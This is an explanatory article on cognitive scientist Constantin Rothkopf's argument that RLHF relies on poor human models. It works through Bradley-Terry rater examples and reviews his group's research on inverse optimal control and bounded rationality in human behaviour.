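# Constantin Rothkopf's case for cognitive models of people in learning from human feedback

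## What Rothkopf has argued, and what current methods assume about people

Constantin Rothkopf is a computational cognitive scientist at TU Darmstadt in Germany. His group builds mathematical models of how people see, decide and move, and uses them to infer from a person's actions what they wanted, believed and could perceive. In July 2024 he and six colleagues organised a workshop on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of that effort relies on learning from people's judgements, and the organisers argued that the usual learning methods rest on poor assumptions about those people.

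The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to maximise a reward function fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. Fitting any such function requires a human model, which is an assumed rule that links what a person wants to the choices, ratings or actions we observe. We need this rule to infer what a person wants from a click on "answer B is better".

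Rothkopf does not appear to have published an essay or talk of his own on RLHF, so his position has to be inferred from his own remarks, which hardly touch on feedback; the workshop text, which he signed with six others; and his papers on human behaviour, which support an argument about feedback that he has not spelled out. These sources are not equally strong evidence of what he thinks.

Rothkopf took his doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and computer science at the University of Rochester in 2009 and joined TU Darmstadt in 2013. He is founding director of its Centre for Cognitive Science and professor of the psychology of information processing, according to the university press release *Improving the understanding of human behavior* (Paradowski, 2022). The release marked a European Research Council grant of almost two million euros over five years for ACTOR, his project on modelling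 behaviour in everyday tasks such as finding one's way through an unfamiliar place or making a sandwich. In October 2026 the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) elected him a Fellow. His group's page, TU Darmstadt's *Psychology of Information Processing*, lists inverse optimal control among its current work. This family of methods infers from behaviour what a person is trying to minimise, and can also recover the person's beliefs and noise levels.

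### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the standard version of RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. The developer collects many of these comparisons and uses them to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it writes answers that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters at this stage, so any errors in how it models them carry over into the finished system.

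The human model enters when the developer turns choices into numbers. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often, with one parameter for how random the choices are. For pairs it is also known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

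Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and β sets how consistent the rater is. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. When β is large, the rater picks the better answer almost every time. With β = 1, the rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time if the reward gap is 1, and about 88% of the time if the gap is 2.

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If many raters compare a single pair, A and B, and A wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted gap r_A − r_B is ln(p/(1−p)) divided by β. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so developers usually set β to 1.

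The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, at a rate that depends only on how far apart the two answers are. For any positive β, the rater still chooses the better answer more than half the time. The formula cannot represent an error that consistently pulls one way, such as a preference for answers that look better than they are, and it has no term for what the rater failed to see.

Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its derivation starts from the same formula. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, the reward doesn't need this kind of human model. The dispute is about tasks where human judgement is the only available standard.

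### A rater who misses errors

In an invented example of the difficulty, a rater compares answer A, which is correct but clumsily written, with answer B, which is fluent but wrong. The rater values correctness at 2 and fluency at 1, chooses according to the formula with β = 1, and notices the error in B only 30% of the time.

When the rater notices, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so the rater picks A about 73% of the time. When the error slips past, B seems both correct and fluent and looks to be worth 3. The rater then picks A only about 27% of the time. Overall:

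P(A) = 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.41

A developer who sees only the choices and fits the standard model to them gets a reward gap of ln(0.41/0.59), or about −0.37. The fitted reward ranks B above A, although the rater values A more, by 1. A language model trained on this reward would learn to write fluent errors.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the estimate just converges on −0.37. Taking a majority vote among three such raters, each catching errors independently, makes things slightly worse, lowering A's win rate to about 36%. Changing β doesn't correct the order either, because any positive β only rescales the fitted gap and leaves it negative. The rater need not be especially careless for this to happen, since with these values the ranking flips whenever the rater catches fewer than half of the errors.

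Suppose the developer knows that 30% of raters notice the error, and also has raters compare two correct answers, one fluent and one clumsy. These answers differ only in fluency, and the fluent one wins 73% of the time, which puts the value of fluency at 1. In the first comparison, the raters who missed the error thought both answers were correct, so they chose on fluency alone and picked A 26.9% of the time. They account for 0.7 × 0.269, or about 0.19, of A's share. The remaining 0.22 comes from the 30% who noticed the error. A must have won about 73% of the time in that group, which means a gap of 1 and a value of 2 for correctness. The developer can recover both values correctly from ordinary clicks once the human model includes the chance of missing an error.

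These two comparisons are not enough to establish that the rater notices 30% of the errors, because a rater who notices half of them and values correctness at only about 1.19 would produce the same percentages. Someone has to measure the noticing rate separately, perhaps by planting known errors and counting how many the raters catch. Experimental psychologists specialize in measuring what people perceive, which is a large part of the case for involving them.

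### The 2024 workshop

The workshop, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, took place in Vienna on 26 July 2024 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Rothkopf organised it with Thomas Kleine Buening, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Aadirupa Saha, Harshit Sikchi and Lirong Xia.

They wrote on the ICML (2024) workshop site that RLHF and learning from demonstrations, in which a system learns by watching people act, "rely on highly questionable assumptions about the meaning of observed human feedback". Their examples were the assumptions that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that everyone gives similar feedback and holds similar opinions. They argued that these assumptions "remain mostly unchallenged by the community", and that researchers keep reusing simplistic feedback models without asking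 whether they suit the case.

The rater who misses errors gives biased feedback, but assuming a uniform population can cause problems even when no one misjudges anything. Suppose half of the raters prefer A by a gap of 2 and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each answer wins half the time, so the standard model fits a gap of zero. The reward model then scores the two answers equally, although every rater has a strong preference. A better psychological model would reveal the disagreement, but it could not settle whose preference ought to count, which is a question more for the theory of voting and collective decisions than for cognitive science.

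The shorter abstract in the conference programme also lists assumptions about rationality in "belief forming", which the longer text does not mention. Of the assumptions listed, this one is closest to Rothkopf's own research. The rater in the example wants the right thing and chooses sensibly given what they believe, but their belief about answer B is wrong.

The organisers wanted to bring different communities together to understand human feedback better, to discuss types of feedback and the mathematical and computational models of it, including their shortcomings, and to discuss promising directions for future work. The text doesn't claim that cognitive science already has the answer. The abstract names computational social choice (the study of voting rules and other ways of combining preferences), behavioural psychology and economics as the disciplines to draw on. Cognitive science appears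 instead in the ICML (2024) call for papers, with "Effort in Decision-Making" as its sample topic. The call also lists bounded rationality, the idea that people choose well within limits of information, time, memory and computation.

Rothkopf signed the 2024 text with six other people, and although it fits his research, it doesn't show who wrote which sentence. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, held in Vancouver in July 2025, had six organisers. Kleine Buening was the only one to return from the first edition, and Rothkopf was not among them. The overview and goals on the ICML (2025) site still repeat the 2024 text almost word for word, which makes it even harder to treat the wording as his.

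They also repeat the claim that these assumptions go mostly unchallenged, a year after a workshop devoted to challenging them. The claim was already overstated in 2024, because other researchers had by then proved results about how a wrong human model affects the learned reward. The narrower complaint that researchers keep reusing the same simple model out of habit is easier to defend. Direct preference optimisation still uses that model's formula, and several papers at the 2025 workshop proposed refinements to the method.

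### What he has said in his own voice

Rothkopf's longest recent public statement on AI is an October 2025 interview, ProLOEWE's *Two scientists in the "Tiefenrausch"*, which he gave with the AI researcher Kristian Kersting. They discuss WhiteBox, a research project they led on making AI systems understandable. "We humans, too, are a kind of black box," Rothkopf says, yet people manage to explain one another's behavior. His example is a child learning to avoid obstacles on a bicycle. Nobody can explain the child's swerve by tracing billions of neurons, but it is easy to understand that the child looked ahead, saw the obstacle and decided to steer left. Cognitive scientists can express such explanations, based on goals, strategies and rules, in mathematics, and WhiteBox was meant to apply them to machines.

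So in the interview, Rothkopf applies the science of people to explaining AI. Human feedback and RLHF don't come up. His work connects to them through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. The project page for TU Darmstadt's *Subproject SP2.2*, the part of WhiteBox on explaining machine behaviour, lists several of his papers on this method as core publications. Some of those papers are about people, including one on noise in human movement. A method that infers a person's goals from their actions is close to what the workshop asked for, but he doesn't make that link in the interview.

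The 2022 press release comes a little closer. Rothkopf promises "a better understanding of human conscious and unconscious decision processes in natural tasks". The release also describes the outlook behind ACTOR, which is that psychologists have catalogued illusions, errors and biases since the nineteenth century, and that computational models can explain them as results of how people process information. Errors explained this way can be predicted, and a reward-learning method could in principle correct for them. The release mentions applications in human-computer interaction and in work with robots that learn, but that sentence is the press office's, not a quotation from Rothkopf.

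In a Bluesky post in April 2025, Rothkopf (2025) praised Matthias Schultheis's doctoral thesis, which he had co-supervised, for its contributions to "understanding bounded actors", people who act as well as their limits allow. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Schultheis (2025) observes that existing inverse methods commonly assume that a person knows the environment fully and follows a fixed policy, whereas real people are uncertain and keep learning. This is a technical version of the workshop's criticism, applied to the methods scientists use to study behaviour.

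Two of his recent talks might have gone further. In March 2025 he spoke at the Interdisciplinary College, a German spring school, but only the talk's title is public: "How can cognitive science help understand what artificial intelligence systems cannot yet do?" In February 2026 he spoke at a reinforcement learning workshop in Mannheim. For that talk there is only a listing by Vincent (2025), in *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning, Mannheim Feb 6th 2026*, which includes him among seven speakers and gives no topic.

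The most direct statement of the view comes from people Rothkopf works alongside. In October 2026 he took part in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In the seminar's outline, *Computational Theories of Interactive Behavior*, the organisers trace current worries about misaligned AI to machines' limited ability to understand people, and call better models of human behaviour "essential for reducing the risk of misalignment". Rothkopf did not write the outline, and his attendance shows only that he takes the question seriously.

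### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these sources support an argument in four steps. It is a reconstruction, and Rothkopf has not published it in this form.

1. **Feedback is evidence about goals only through a human model.** The workshop text implies this when it speaks of the "meaning" of feedback, and it is hard to dispute. In the example above, the same clicks gave a gap of −0.37 under one human model and 1 under another.

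2. **The usual human models are wrong in systematic ways.** This is the workshop's central claim, and Rothkopf signed it. "Systematic" matters here, because purely random errors would wash out as the data grew.

3. **Cognitive science has better models.** Here the support comes from Rothkopf's own research more than from the workshop, which only invited the discussion. His group has mostly studied eye movements, navigation, reaching and other physical tasks. Whether models built for those carry over to someone comparing two paragraphs of text is an open question.

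4. **Using the better models would improve what AI systems learn.** The Dagstuhl organisers assert this and the workshop organisers hope for it, but neither text offers a demonstration. The invented rater shows that it can happen when the developer knows how often people miss errors. It also shows how delicate the repair is: a developer who put the noticing rate at 20% instead of 30% would get the order of the two answers right, but would put the value of correctness at about 4.2, more than double the true figure.

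## Perceptual uncertainty, motor noise and effort as causes of variable behaviour

Rothkopf was inferring preferences from imperfect choices long before the 2024 workshop. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treated the two problems in its title as one. Preference elicitation, a problem from decision theory, means finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much, often from choices between fixed options. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the preferences from a sequence of actions, each of which changes the options that come next.

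In their set-up, an observer knows how actions change the situation but never sees the rewards. The observer starts with one prior (a distribution of initial beliefs) over possible reward functions and another over how an agent with a given reward function behaves. Bayes' rule combines these with the recorded actions into an updated distribution over the agent's preferences and its way of choosing. The second prior is the human model, and here they used the Boltzmann choice model, applied to the long-run value of each action:

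P(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(η · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter η plays the same role as β in the comparison formula. The method infers η along with the rewards and uses the priors to separate the two.

A machine that learns the agent's preferences can then outperform the agent by the agent's own standard. Someone who takes the better turning only 80% of the time still reveals which turning they prefer, and the machine can take it every time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The simpler of their two algorithms consistently beat the demonstrator, while three earlier methods on average did not. But the demonstrators were simulated and chose by the same Boltzmann rule that the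 method assumed, so the tests don't show what happens when the model of the human is wrong.

### Noise that looks like a dislike of effort

When a person reaches for a cup, their hand lands in a slightly different place each time. Some of that variation comes from uncertainty in what they see and some from noise in their muscles. People also cut movements short to save effort, and they can be mistaken about where the cup is. The Boltzmann rule represents all of these causes with a single randomness parameter.

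Inverse optimal control offers a way to separate these causes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems with quadratic costs. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, extended it to the kinds of noise that researchers find in human movement. Reduced to one dimension, their model of the person is:

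State: x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + v·ξ_t + c·u_t·ε_t

Observation: y_t = h·x_t + w·ω_t + d·x_t·ε′_t

Cost: J = E[Σ (q·x_t² + r·u_t²)]

Here x could be the distance between hand and target, u is the motor command, and y is what the person perceives. The Greek letters with a time index are random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person picks commands that keep the expected cost J low, where q sets how much being off target adds to J and r sets how much effort adds.

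The terms with c and d represent signal-dependent noise, which grows with the size of the command or the stimulus. In the muscles, doubling the strength of the command doubles this noise. In perception, uncertainty grows in proportion to the magnitude of the stimulus, which is known as Weber's law. With h = 1, d = 0.1 and no other noise, a person is typically off by about 1 cm when judging a distance of 10 cm, and by about 10 cm when judging a distance of one metre.

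An invented case with a single movement shows how this noise can distort an inference about goals. Let a, b and q all be 1, and suppose the person sees the distance x perfectly. The expected cost of a command u is then

(x + u)² + v² + c²·u² + r·u²

Motor noise (c²) and effort (r) both multiply u², so the best command, u = −x / (1 + c² + r), depends on them only through their sum. Someone with c = 0.5 who doesn't mind effort will aim to cover 80% of the distance, because a stronger command would make the movement too variable. Someone with no motor noise and an effort weight of 0.25 will also aim for 80%. A researcher who fits only average movements, using a model without signal-dependent noise, would conclude that both people dislike effort.

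An observer can tell the two people apart by the scatter in their landing points. The first person's landing points spread out as the distance grows, with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 times the distance, while the second person's spread stays the same. The Boltzmann rule treats this scatter as merely random choice.

### Working back from the movement

In the full model the person never sees x itself. They keep a running estimate x̂, correct it with each new observation, and act on the estimate:

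Belief: x̂_{t+1} = a·x̂_t + b·u_t + K_t·(y_t − h·x̂_t)

Action: u_t = −L_t·x̂_t

K sets how far a surprising observation moves the person's belief, and L sets how strongly the person acts on that belief. The noise levels and costs determine both.

The researcher sees only the movement. The observations, beliefs and motor commands are all hidden, and because a belief carries traces of everything the person has perceived so far, the next position depends on the whole history and not just on the current position. Schultheis and colleagues deal with this by keeping a distribution over what the person might believe. For any candidate set of costs, the procedure runs as follows:

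1. Solve the person's own problem, which gives K and L.
2. Take the current distribution over the person's belief and project position and belief together one step ahead.
3. Compare the prediction with the position that the researcher recorded. The probability density of that position is the step's contribution to the likelihood.
4. Use the recorded position to update the distribution over the belief, and repeat.

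Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood of the whole movement, and the best estimate is the set of costs that makes this likelihood largest. Much of the information is in the order of events. If a person's hand veers left and they correct it at once, a muscle error is the more likely cause. If the hand keeps heading for the wrong place, the person is probably wrong about where the target is.

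The main test was a simulated arm movement with three unknown costs, for effort and for the hand's final velocity and acceleration. The estimates of these costs had an error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, which rose to 1.766 when the inference left out signal-dependent noise. A stronger baseline, which used constant noise set to the true average level in the simulated movements, still had an error of 0.702.

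The method did less well when it received only the hand's position, as it would in many real experiments. Its errors rose roughly fivefold for the velocity cost and eightfold for the acceleration cost, yet movements simulated from the wrong estimates looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers suspected that quite different costs can produce nearly the same behaviour.

The only real movement data in the paper came from a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Simulations with the inferred costs closely resembled the monkey's reaches. This tests how well the model fits the data, but not whether the inferred costs are correct, because nobody has an independent measure of a monkey's effort costs.

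### Random actions or noisy perception

The 2021 examples inferred only costs. Schultheis and colleagues took the noise levels and the dynamics (how commands move the arm) as given, reasoning that movement scientists often know these fairly well. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues inferred noise levels as well. They also allowed non-linear dynamics, such as those of a two-joint arm, by approximating them as linear around the recorded movement.

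They compared their method with maximum causal entropy, a common approach in inverse reinforcement learning that puts the variability into the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions:

P(u | x) = exp(Q(x, u) − V(x))

V only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so this is the Boltzmann form again. The action depends on the true state x, which means the agent sees perfectly and then acts somewhat at random, preferring better actions. In the model of Straub and colleagues, the action depends instead on the agent's belief, which may be wrong. They also keep some randomness in the policy, so the two explanations can be compared on the same data.

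For each of four tasks, they drew 100 sets of costs and noise levels, simulated 50 movements from each set, and tried to recover them from the movements. The table gives the median relative error, where 0.11 means an estimate was off by 11%.

| Simulated task | Straub and colleagues | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
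| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The paper describes reaching and navigation as "human behavioral tasks", but no people took part. The agents perceived and moved exactly as the new method assumes, which gave it an advantage over a baseline that doesn't account for noisy perception. The results are good evidence that the method can recover costs and noise when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether those assumptions hold for people.

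### The detour towards the light

The light-dark task, which roboticists introduced in 2010, is the clearest case of perception passing for preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light at horizontal position 5, and it sees its own position less clearly the further it is from the light:

y_t = x_t + σ·|x_{t,1} − 5|·w_t

Here x_{t,1} is the agent's horizontal position and w_t is random noise. With σ = 0.2, the agent's readings of its position have a standard deviation of 1 when it is five units from the light and 0.2 when it is one unit away. A sensible agent therefore walks towards the light first to work out where it is, even when the target lies the other way, and then heads for the target.

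An observer could also explain the detour by supposing that the agent likes light. Straub and colleagues built this possibility into the cost:

J = (x_T − p)² + Σ [½·u_t² + c·(x_{t,1} − 5)²]

The first term penalises ending up away from the target p, and the second penalises effort. The third penalises time spent far from the light, so c measures how much the agent likes being near it. They simulated 100 paths of an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, so it went to the light only to see better. Their method's estimates of σ and c were close to these values. The maximum causal entropy baseline located the target but got σ wrong, and its estimate of c implied that the agent made the detour because it liked the lit side of the room.

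This difference would affect how a machine should help the agent. If the agent likes light, the machine should let it stay in the light, but if the agent only needs to know its own location, the machine could tell it so that it doesn't have to walk there.

The result is less clear-cut in the paper's appendix, where Straub and colleagues repeated the test with 100 different combinations of target, σ and c. The two methods estimated the liking for light about equally well, and the baseline located the target more accurately. The baseline failed completely only on perceptual uncertainty. So it did mistake a need to see for a liking for light in the featured example, but the wider test doesn't show that it generally gets the liking wrong. Another simulation in the appendix suggests that the problem is hard because adding a real liking for light hardly changes the path of an agent that already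 takes its own uncertainty into account.

### Checking the estimates against people

This work first used human data in a study of tracking. In continuous psychophysics, a person follows a moving target for a few minutes instead of making hundreds of separate yes-or-no judgements. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed recordings of three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurry blob as it wandered across a noisy screen. The same three people had also done a conventional forced-choice test with the same blobs, which separately measured how precisely they could see each one.

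The usual analysis of such data treats the person as an ideal observer whose hand goes wherever they think the blob is. It uses the Kalman filter, a standard formula for estimating a moving position from noisy readings. Its only free parameter is perceptual uncertainty, so it counts the effects of shaky hands and reluctance to move as poor eyesight. Straub and Rothkopf added the missing causes in three further models. The second model includes motor noise and uncertainty about the cursor, and the third adds a cost of effort. The fourth, the "subjective actor", also allows the person to hold false beliefs about how the blob moves.

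The fourth model predicted the tracking best for all three people. Its fit also suggested that two of them expected the blob to keep drifting in one direction for a while, although its path was a pure random walk. Someone with that belief overshoots and has to come back, which would appear as noise in a simpler model.

The richer model's inferred uncertainty correlated strongly with the forced-choice values across blob sizes, above 0.88 for every person. The ideal observer's estimates correlated just as strongly, so the correlation does not favour the richer model. But the richer model's estimates were closer to the forced-choice values in absolute terms. Excluding the faintest blob, they averaged 2.39 times those values, compared with 3.46 times for the ideal observer. For the faintest blob, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87.

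The article originally gave ratios of 1.20 and 1.73 for the main comparison. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, explained that their code had multiplied the forced-choice values by √2 instead of dividing them by it, which halved both ratios. They wrote that no conclusion changed qualitatively, and the richer model does keep its relative advantage. But its corrected estimate is more than double the independent measurement, rather than 20% above it, so the two are no longer close.

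Conventional tests of perception also disagree with one another, so the forced-choice values are not a perfect standard either. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up tracking very faint blobs that they can still see, or that the eye pools faint signals over a longer time. Even so, the method is better at ranking conditions than at measuring absolute uncertainty. Correcting a rater's feedback for missed errors requires an absolute value, as the noticing-rate example showed.

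According to *Study protocol TransTAM*, clinical researchers also plan to use the framework, because earlier studies have linked anxiety to motor variability and depression to effort feeling more burdensome.

### What the method takes for granted

All three inverse optimal control papers, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, assume that people act close to optimally given their noise, costs and beliefs. If someone instead plans badly or follows a habit, their mistakes would distort the estimates of whichever costs or noise levels are being fitted. The researcher must also specify the form of the dynamics, the noise and the cost function, because the method estimates only their parameters.

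Straub and colleagues list further limits. Their method tracks beliefs as bell curves, so it will probably go wrong when a person is considering two distinct possibilities, such as the target being behind one door or the other. They also don't expect it to scale to many unknown parameters, where several explanations may fit equally well. Both problems may well arise when a rater chooses between two essays, and nobody has equations that describe reading an essay as well as existing ones describe moving an arm.

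### Advice that a robot may mishear

One study from Rothkopf's group does have people teaching a machine. Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, with Rothkopf and Dorothea Koert as co-authors, had ten participants advise a robot arm on making pancake batter. They used spoken keywords and gestures. One classifier interpreted the speech and another the gestures, and each gave a probability for every possible action. The robot multiplied the two and rescaled the results to sum to 1:

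P(action | speech, gesture) ∝ P(action | speech) · P(action | gesture)

An unsure classifier spreads its probability widely, so it has little influence on the product. Suppose the gesture classifier gives 0.50 to "flower", 0.45 to "flour" and 0.05 to "roll", while the speech classifier gives them 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40. An earlier method chose the answer of the more confident classifier when the two disagreed, so it would pick the flower. Multiplying gives flour a probability of about 0.68. The robot then draws its action at random from the combined probabilities. Multiplying is optimal if the two classifiers' errors are independent given the intended action and all actions are equally likely beforehand.

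Trick and colleagues deliberately made confusion likely by placing the flour next to the flowers and choosing keywords that sound alike. Each participant gave advice during the first 20 attempts at the task, once with each method. For all ten participants, the robot learned faster with the new rule than without advice. The new rule performed better than the earlier method for six of them and about the same for the other four, because one classifier recognised the flour clearly in those cases.

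The uncertainty in this study is the robot's uncertainty about what the person said or pointed at. The robot would give full weight to a participant's clear request for the wrong ingredient. It could eventually recover from such advice because it also received a reward of 100 for finished batter and −100 for a failure. A reward model trained only on human comparisons has no second source to correct it. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) presents an algorithm for people whose advice is wrong in some situations but still useful in others. Koert worked on both studies, but Rothkopf is not an author of the second.

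## Bounded rationality, and whether behaviour can separate goals from beliefs

In the models that Rothkopf's group fits to behaviour, a boundedly rational person takes the best action available given what they can perceive, what they believe and how reliably they can move. The person never sees the true state s, such as the distance to a target. They get a noisy reading m, combine it with a prior (what they expected before looking), and choose

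a* = the action a that minimises E[ℓ(r, s) | m]

Here r is what the hand does when the person intends a, and ℓ is the loss from the outcome. The average covers everything the person is unsure of, including the true distance and the difference between a and r.

Someone who follows this formula still makes random errors, because their readings and movements are noisy. They can also show a systematic bias. Suppose targets lie around 100 cm away, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the person's readings are typically off by 10 cm. If they trust every reading, their average squared error is 100. The best response to such poor eyesight is to move each estimate halfway back towards 100 cm. This lowers the error to 50, but it also makes them consistently overestimate near targets and underestimate far ones.

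Another person might wrongly expect targets around 80 cm and adjust their responses towards that figure. This bias makes them less accurate, raising their average squared error to 150. Under the formula, their choices are still good given their false belief.

### When a catching rule is optimal

Catching a fly ball in baseball is a well-known test of whether people plan or use rules of thumb. Theories differ on whether outfielders predict where the ball will land and run there, or follow a simple visual rule. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has taken the visual rule as evidence that people rely on a toolbox of shortcuts.

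One such rule is to run so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a steady rate. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that stays up for a time T and travels horizontally at speed v has height (g/2)·t·(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v·(T − t). Someone standing at the landing point therefore sees

tan(elevation) = g·t / (2v)

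which rises steadily. If it rises ever faster, the ball is going over the fielder's head, and if the rise slows, the ball will drop in front. The fielder can correct for either without working out where the ball will land.

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann, Rothkopf and colleagues (2016) asked when an optimal planner would behave this way. Their simulated fielder sees the ball less clearly when the ball is far away or off the centre of gaze, reacts with a delay, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. Its objective penalises ending up away from the ball, effort and uncertainty. At every step it plans the rest of the run but carries out only the first action of that plan.

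They first recreated an earlier human experiment in which the ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from the landing point. The planner's run satisfied all four catching rules from the literature about as precisely as people's runs had, and still satisfied them when the distances were doubled. They then sent the ball over the fielder's head, too far to reach by running backwards. The planner broke the rules by turning away, sprinting, and looking round again near the end.

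In this second situation they varied how predictable the ball's flight was, relative to the noise in vision, and how long the reaction delay was, relative to the flight:

| Conditions | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Predictable flight, short delay | Turns to the ball as soon as possible and tracks it |
| Predictable flight, long delay | Runs to the predicted landing point without looking back |
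| Unpredictable flight, short delay | Alternates between running and looking |
| Unpredictable flight, long delay | Misses the ball |

If the fielder can keep the ball in view from where he starts, unpredictable flight and a short reaction delay lead to a purely reactive strategy, as the rules prescribe. An outfielder with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a three-second flight has time to react, but the catcher behind the plate often does not and has to predict the ball's path.

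These results come from simulations whose cost function favours watching the ball, because it penalises uncertainty at every moment. Belousov and colleagues defend the penalty as compensation for a simplification in how the fielder plans. The match with human runs shows that a sensible planner could produce them, but someone who simply follows the rule would run the same way. The two would run differently only when the ball can't be caught by following the rule, so an observer has to choose such a situation to tell which kind of fielder they are watching.

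### A low expectation or a fear of overshooting

The same ambiguity arises between beliefs and costs. In an invented example, two people slide a puck to a target, and both can place it exactly where they aim. The error in their readings of the target's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and so do their priors. Each person's belief is therefore centred halfway between the prior mean and the reading, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 cm.

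Ada expects targets around 90 cm and minds overshooting and undershooting equally. Ben expects them around 100 cm, but he minds each centimetre of overshoot about 3.2 times as much as a centimetre of undershoot. His best aim is therefore 5 cm below the centre of his belief, where there is only a 24% chance that the target is nearer than his aim.

- Ada aims at (90 + m)/2 = 45 + m/2
- Ben aims at (100 + m)/2 − 5 = 45 + m/2

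Ada and Ben respond identically to every reading, so no number of trials under these conditions can tell them apart. The difference still matters when a machine acts for them. If the machine's own camera is blurry, it should aim at the centre of its belief for Ada, because her low expectation is a mistake. For Ben it should aim a little short, because he prefers to err on that side.

Dimming the target makes it easier to detect the difference between Ada's and Ben's aims. If the readings are now off by 20 cm and both people know it, each gives the prior four times the weight of the reading, and the standard deviation of their belief grows to about 8.9 cm. For a reading of 100 cm, Ada now aims at 92 cm and Ben at about 93.7 cm. Their aims scatter by about 4 cm from trial to trial, so an average over 45 trials is accurate to about 0.6 cm, which is enough to detect the gap of about 1.7 cm.

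This works only if the dim light doesn't change how bad Ben considers overshooting and undershooting. If it also makes him more cautious, so that he considers overshooting 4.4 times as bad as undershooting, he aims at 92 cm too.

### Fitting priors, costs and noise together

Researchers have often assumed bell-shaped beliefs and quadratic costs so that the best action has a formula. With other costs, the researcher must search for the best action numerically, and repeat the search for every reading and every candidate combination of prior, cost and noise. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), with Rothkopf as senior author, trained a neural network to replace that search.

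The network takes the person's noise levels, prior and cost parameters, together with one reading, and returns an action. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Draw a random set of parameters and a reading, and let the network propose an action.
2. Draw possible true states from the belief that such a person would hold, and possible slips of the hand.
3. Average the person's cost over these draws.
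4. Adjust the network to lower that average, and repeat with new parameters.

The person's cost function serves as the training signal, so nobody has to compute the right answers in advance. After 500,000 repetitions, which took ten minutes, the network approximates the best action across the whole range of parameters. The researcher can then calculate how probable a person's responses are under each combination of parameters, and use Bayes' rule to get a distribution over the combinations. Drawing 20,000 samples from that distribution took ten seconds for a typical set of 60 trials.

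For quadratic costs, which have an exact solution to compare against, the network recovered the parameters of 100 simulated people as well as the exact solution did. But even the exact solution could not determine both the perceptual noise and the width of the prior, so the researchers fixed the noise at its true value, which they would have to measure in a real experiment.

When they let the penalties for overshooting and undershooting differ, the estimates had the same problem as with Ada and Ben. The inferred prior mean and asymmetry rose and fell together, and fixing either at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

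Straub and colleagues then tested the remedy by simulating a person who undershoots to save effort and changing the visibility. With 45 trials at each of two noise levels, they recovered both the prior mean and the effort cost with good precision. With 90 trials at a single level, the two estimates were less certain and harder to separate. As in the invented case, the remedy relies on the prior or the costs staying the same between conditions.

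They also applied the method to people from three earlier experiments, comparing seven cost functions and showing one participant from each experiment in detail. The first threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away, overshooting the near ones and undershooting the far ones. The inferred prior was centred close to the actual average distance of 2.15 metres, and a cost function that penalises overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the rest. The second slid a virtual puck, and the data were not enough to tell the cost functions apart and left the prior very uncertain.

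The third participant had to produce forces of 10 to 160 newtons and did so quite accurately. The prior inferred for this participant depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed. The best fit came from a cost function with one term proportional to the error and a quadratic term for effort. A researcher who chose another cost function for convenience could have reached a very different conclusion about what this person believed.

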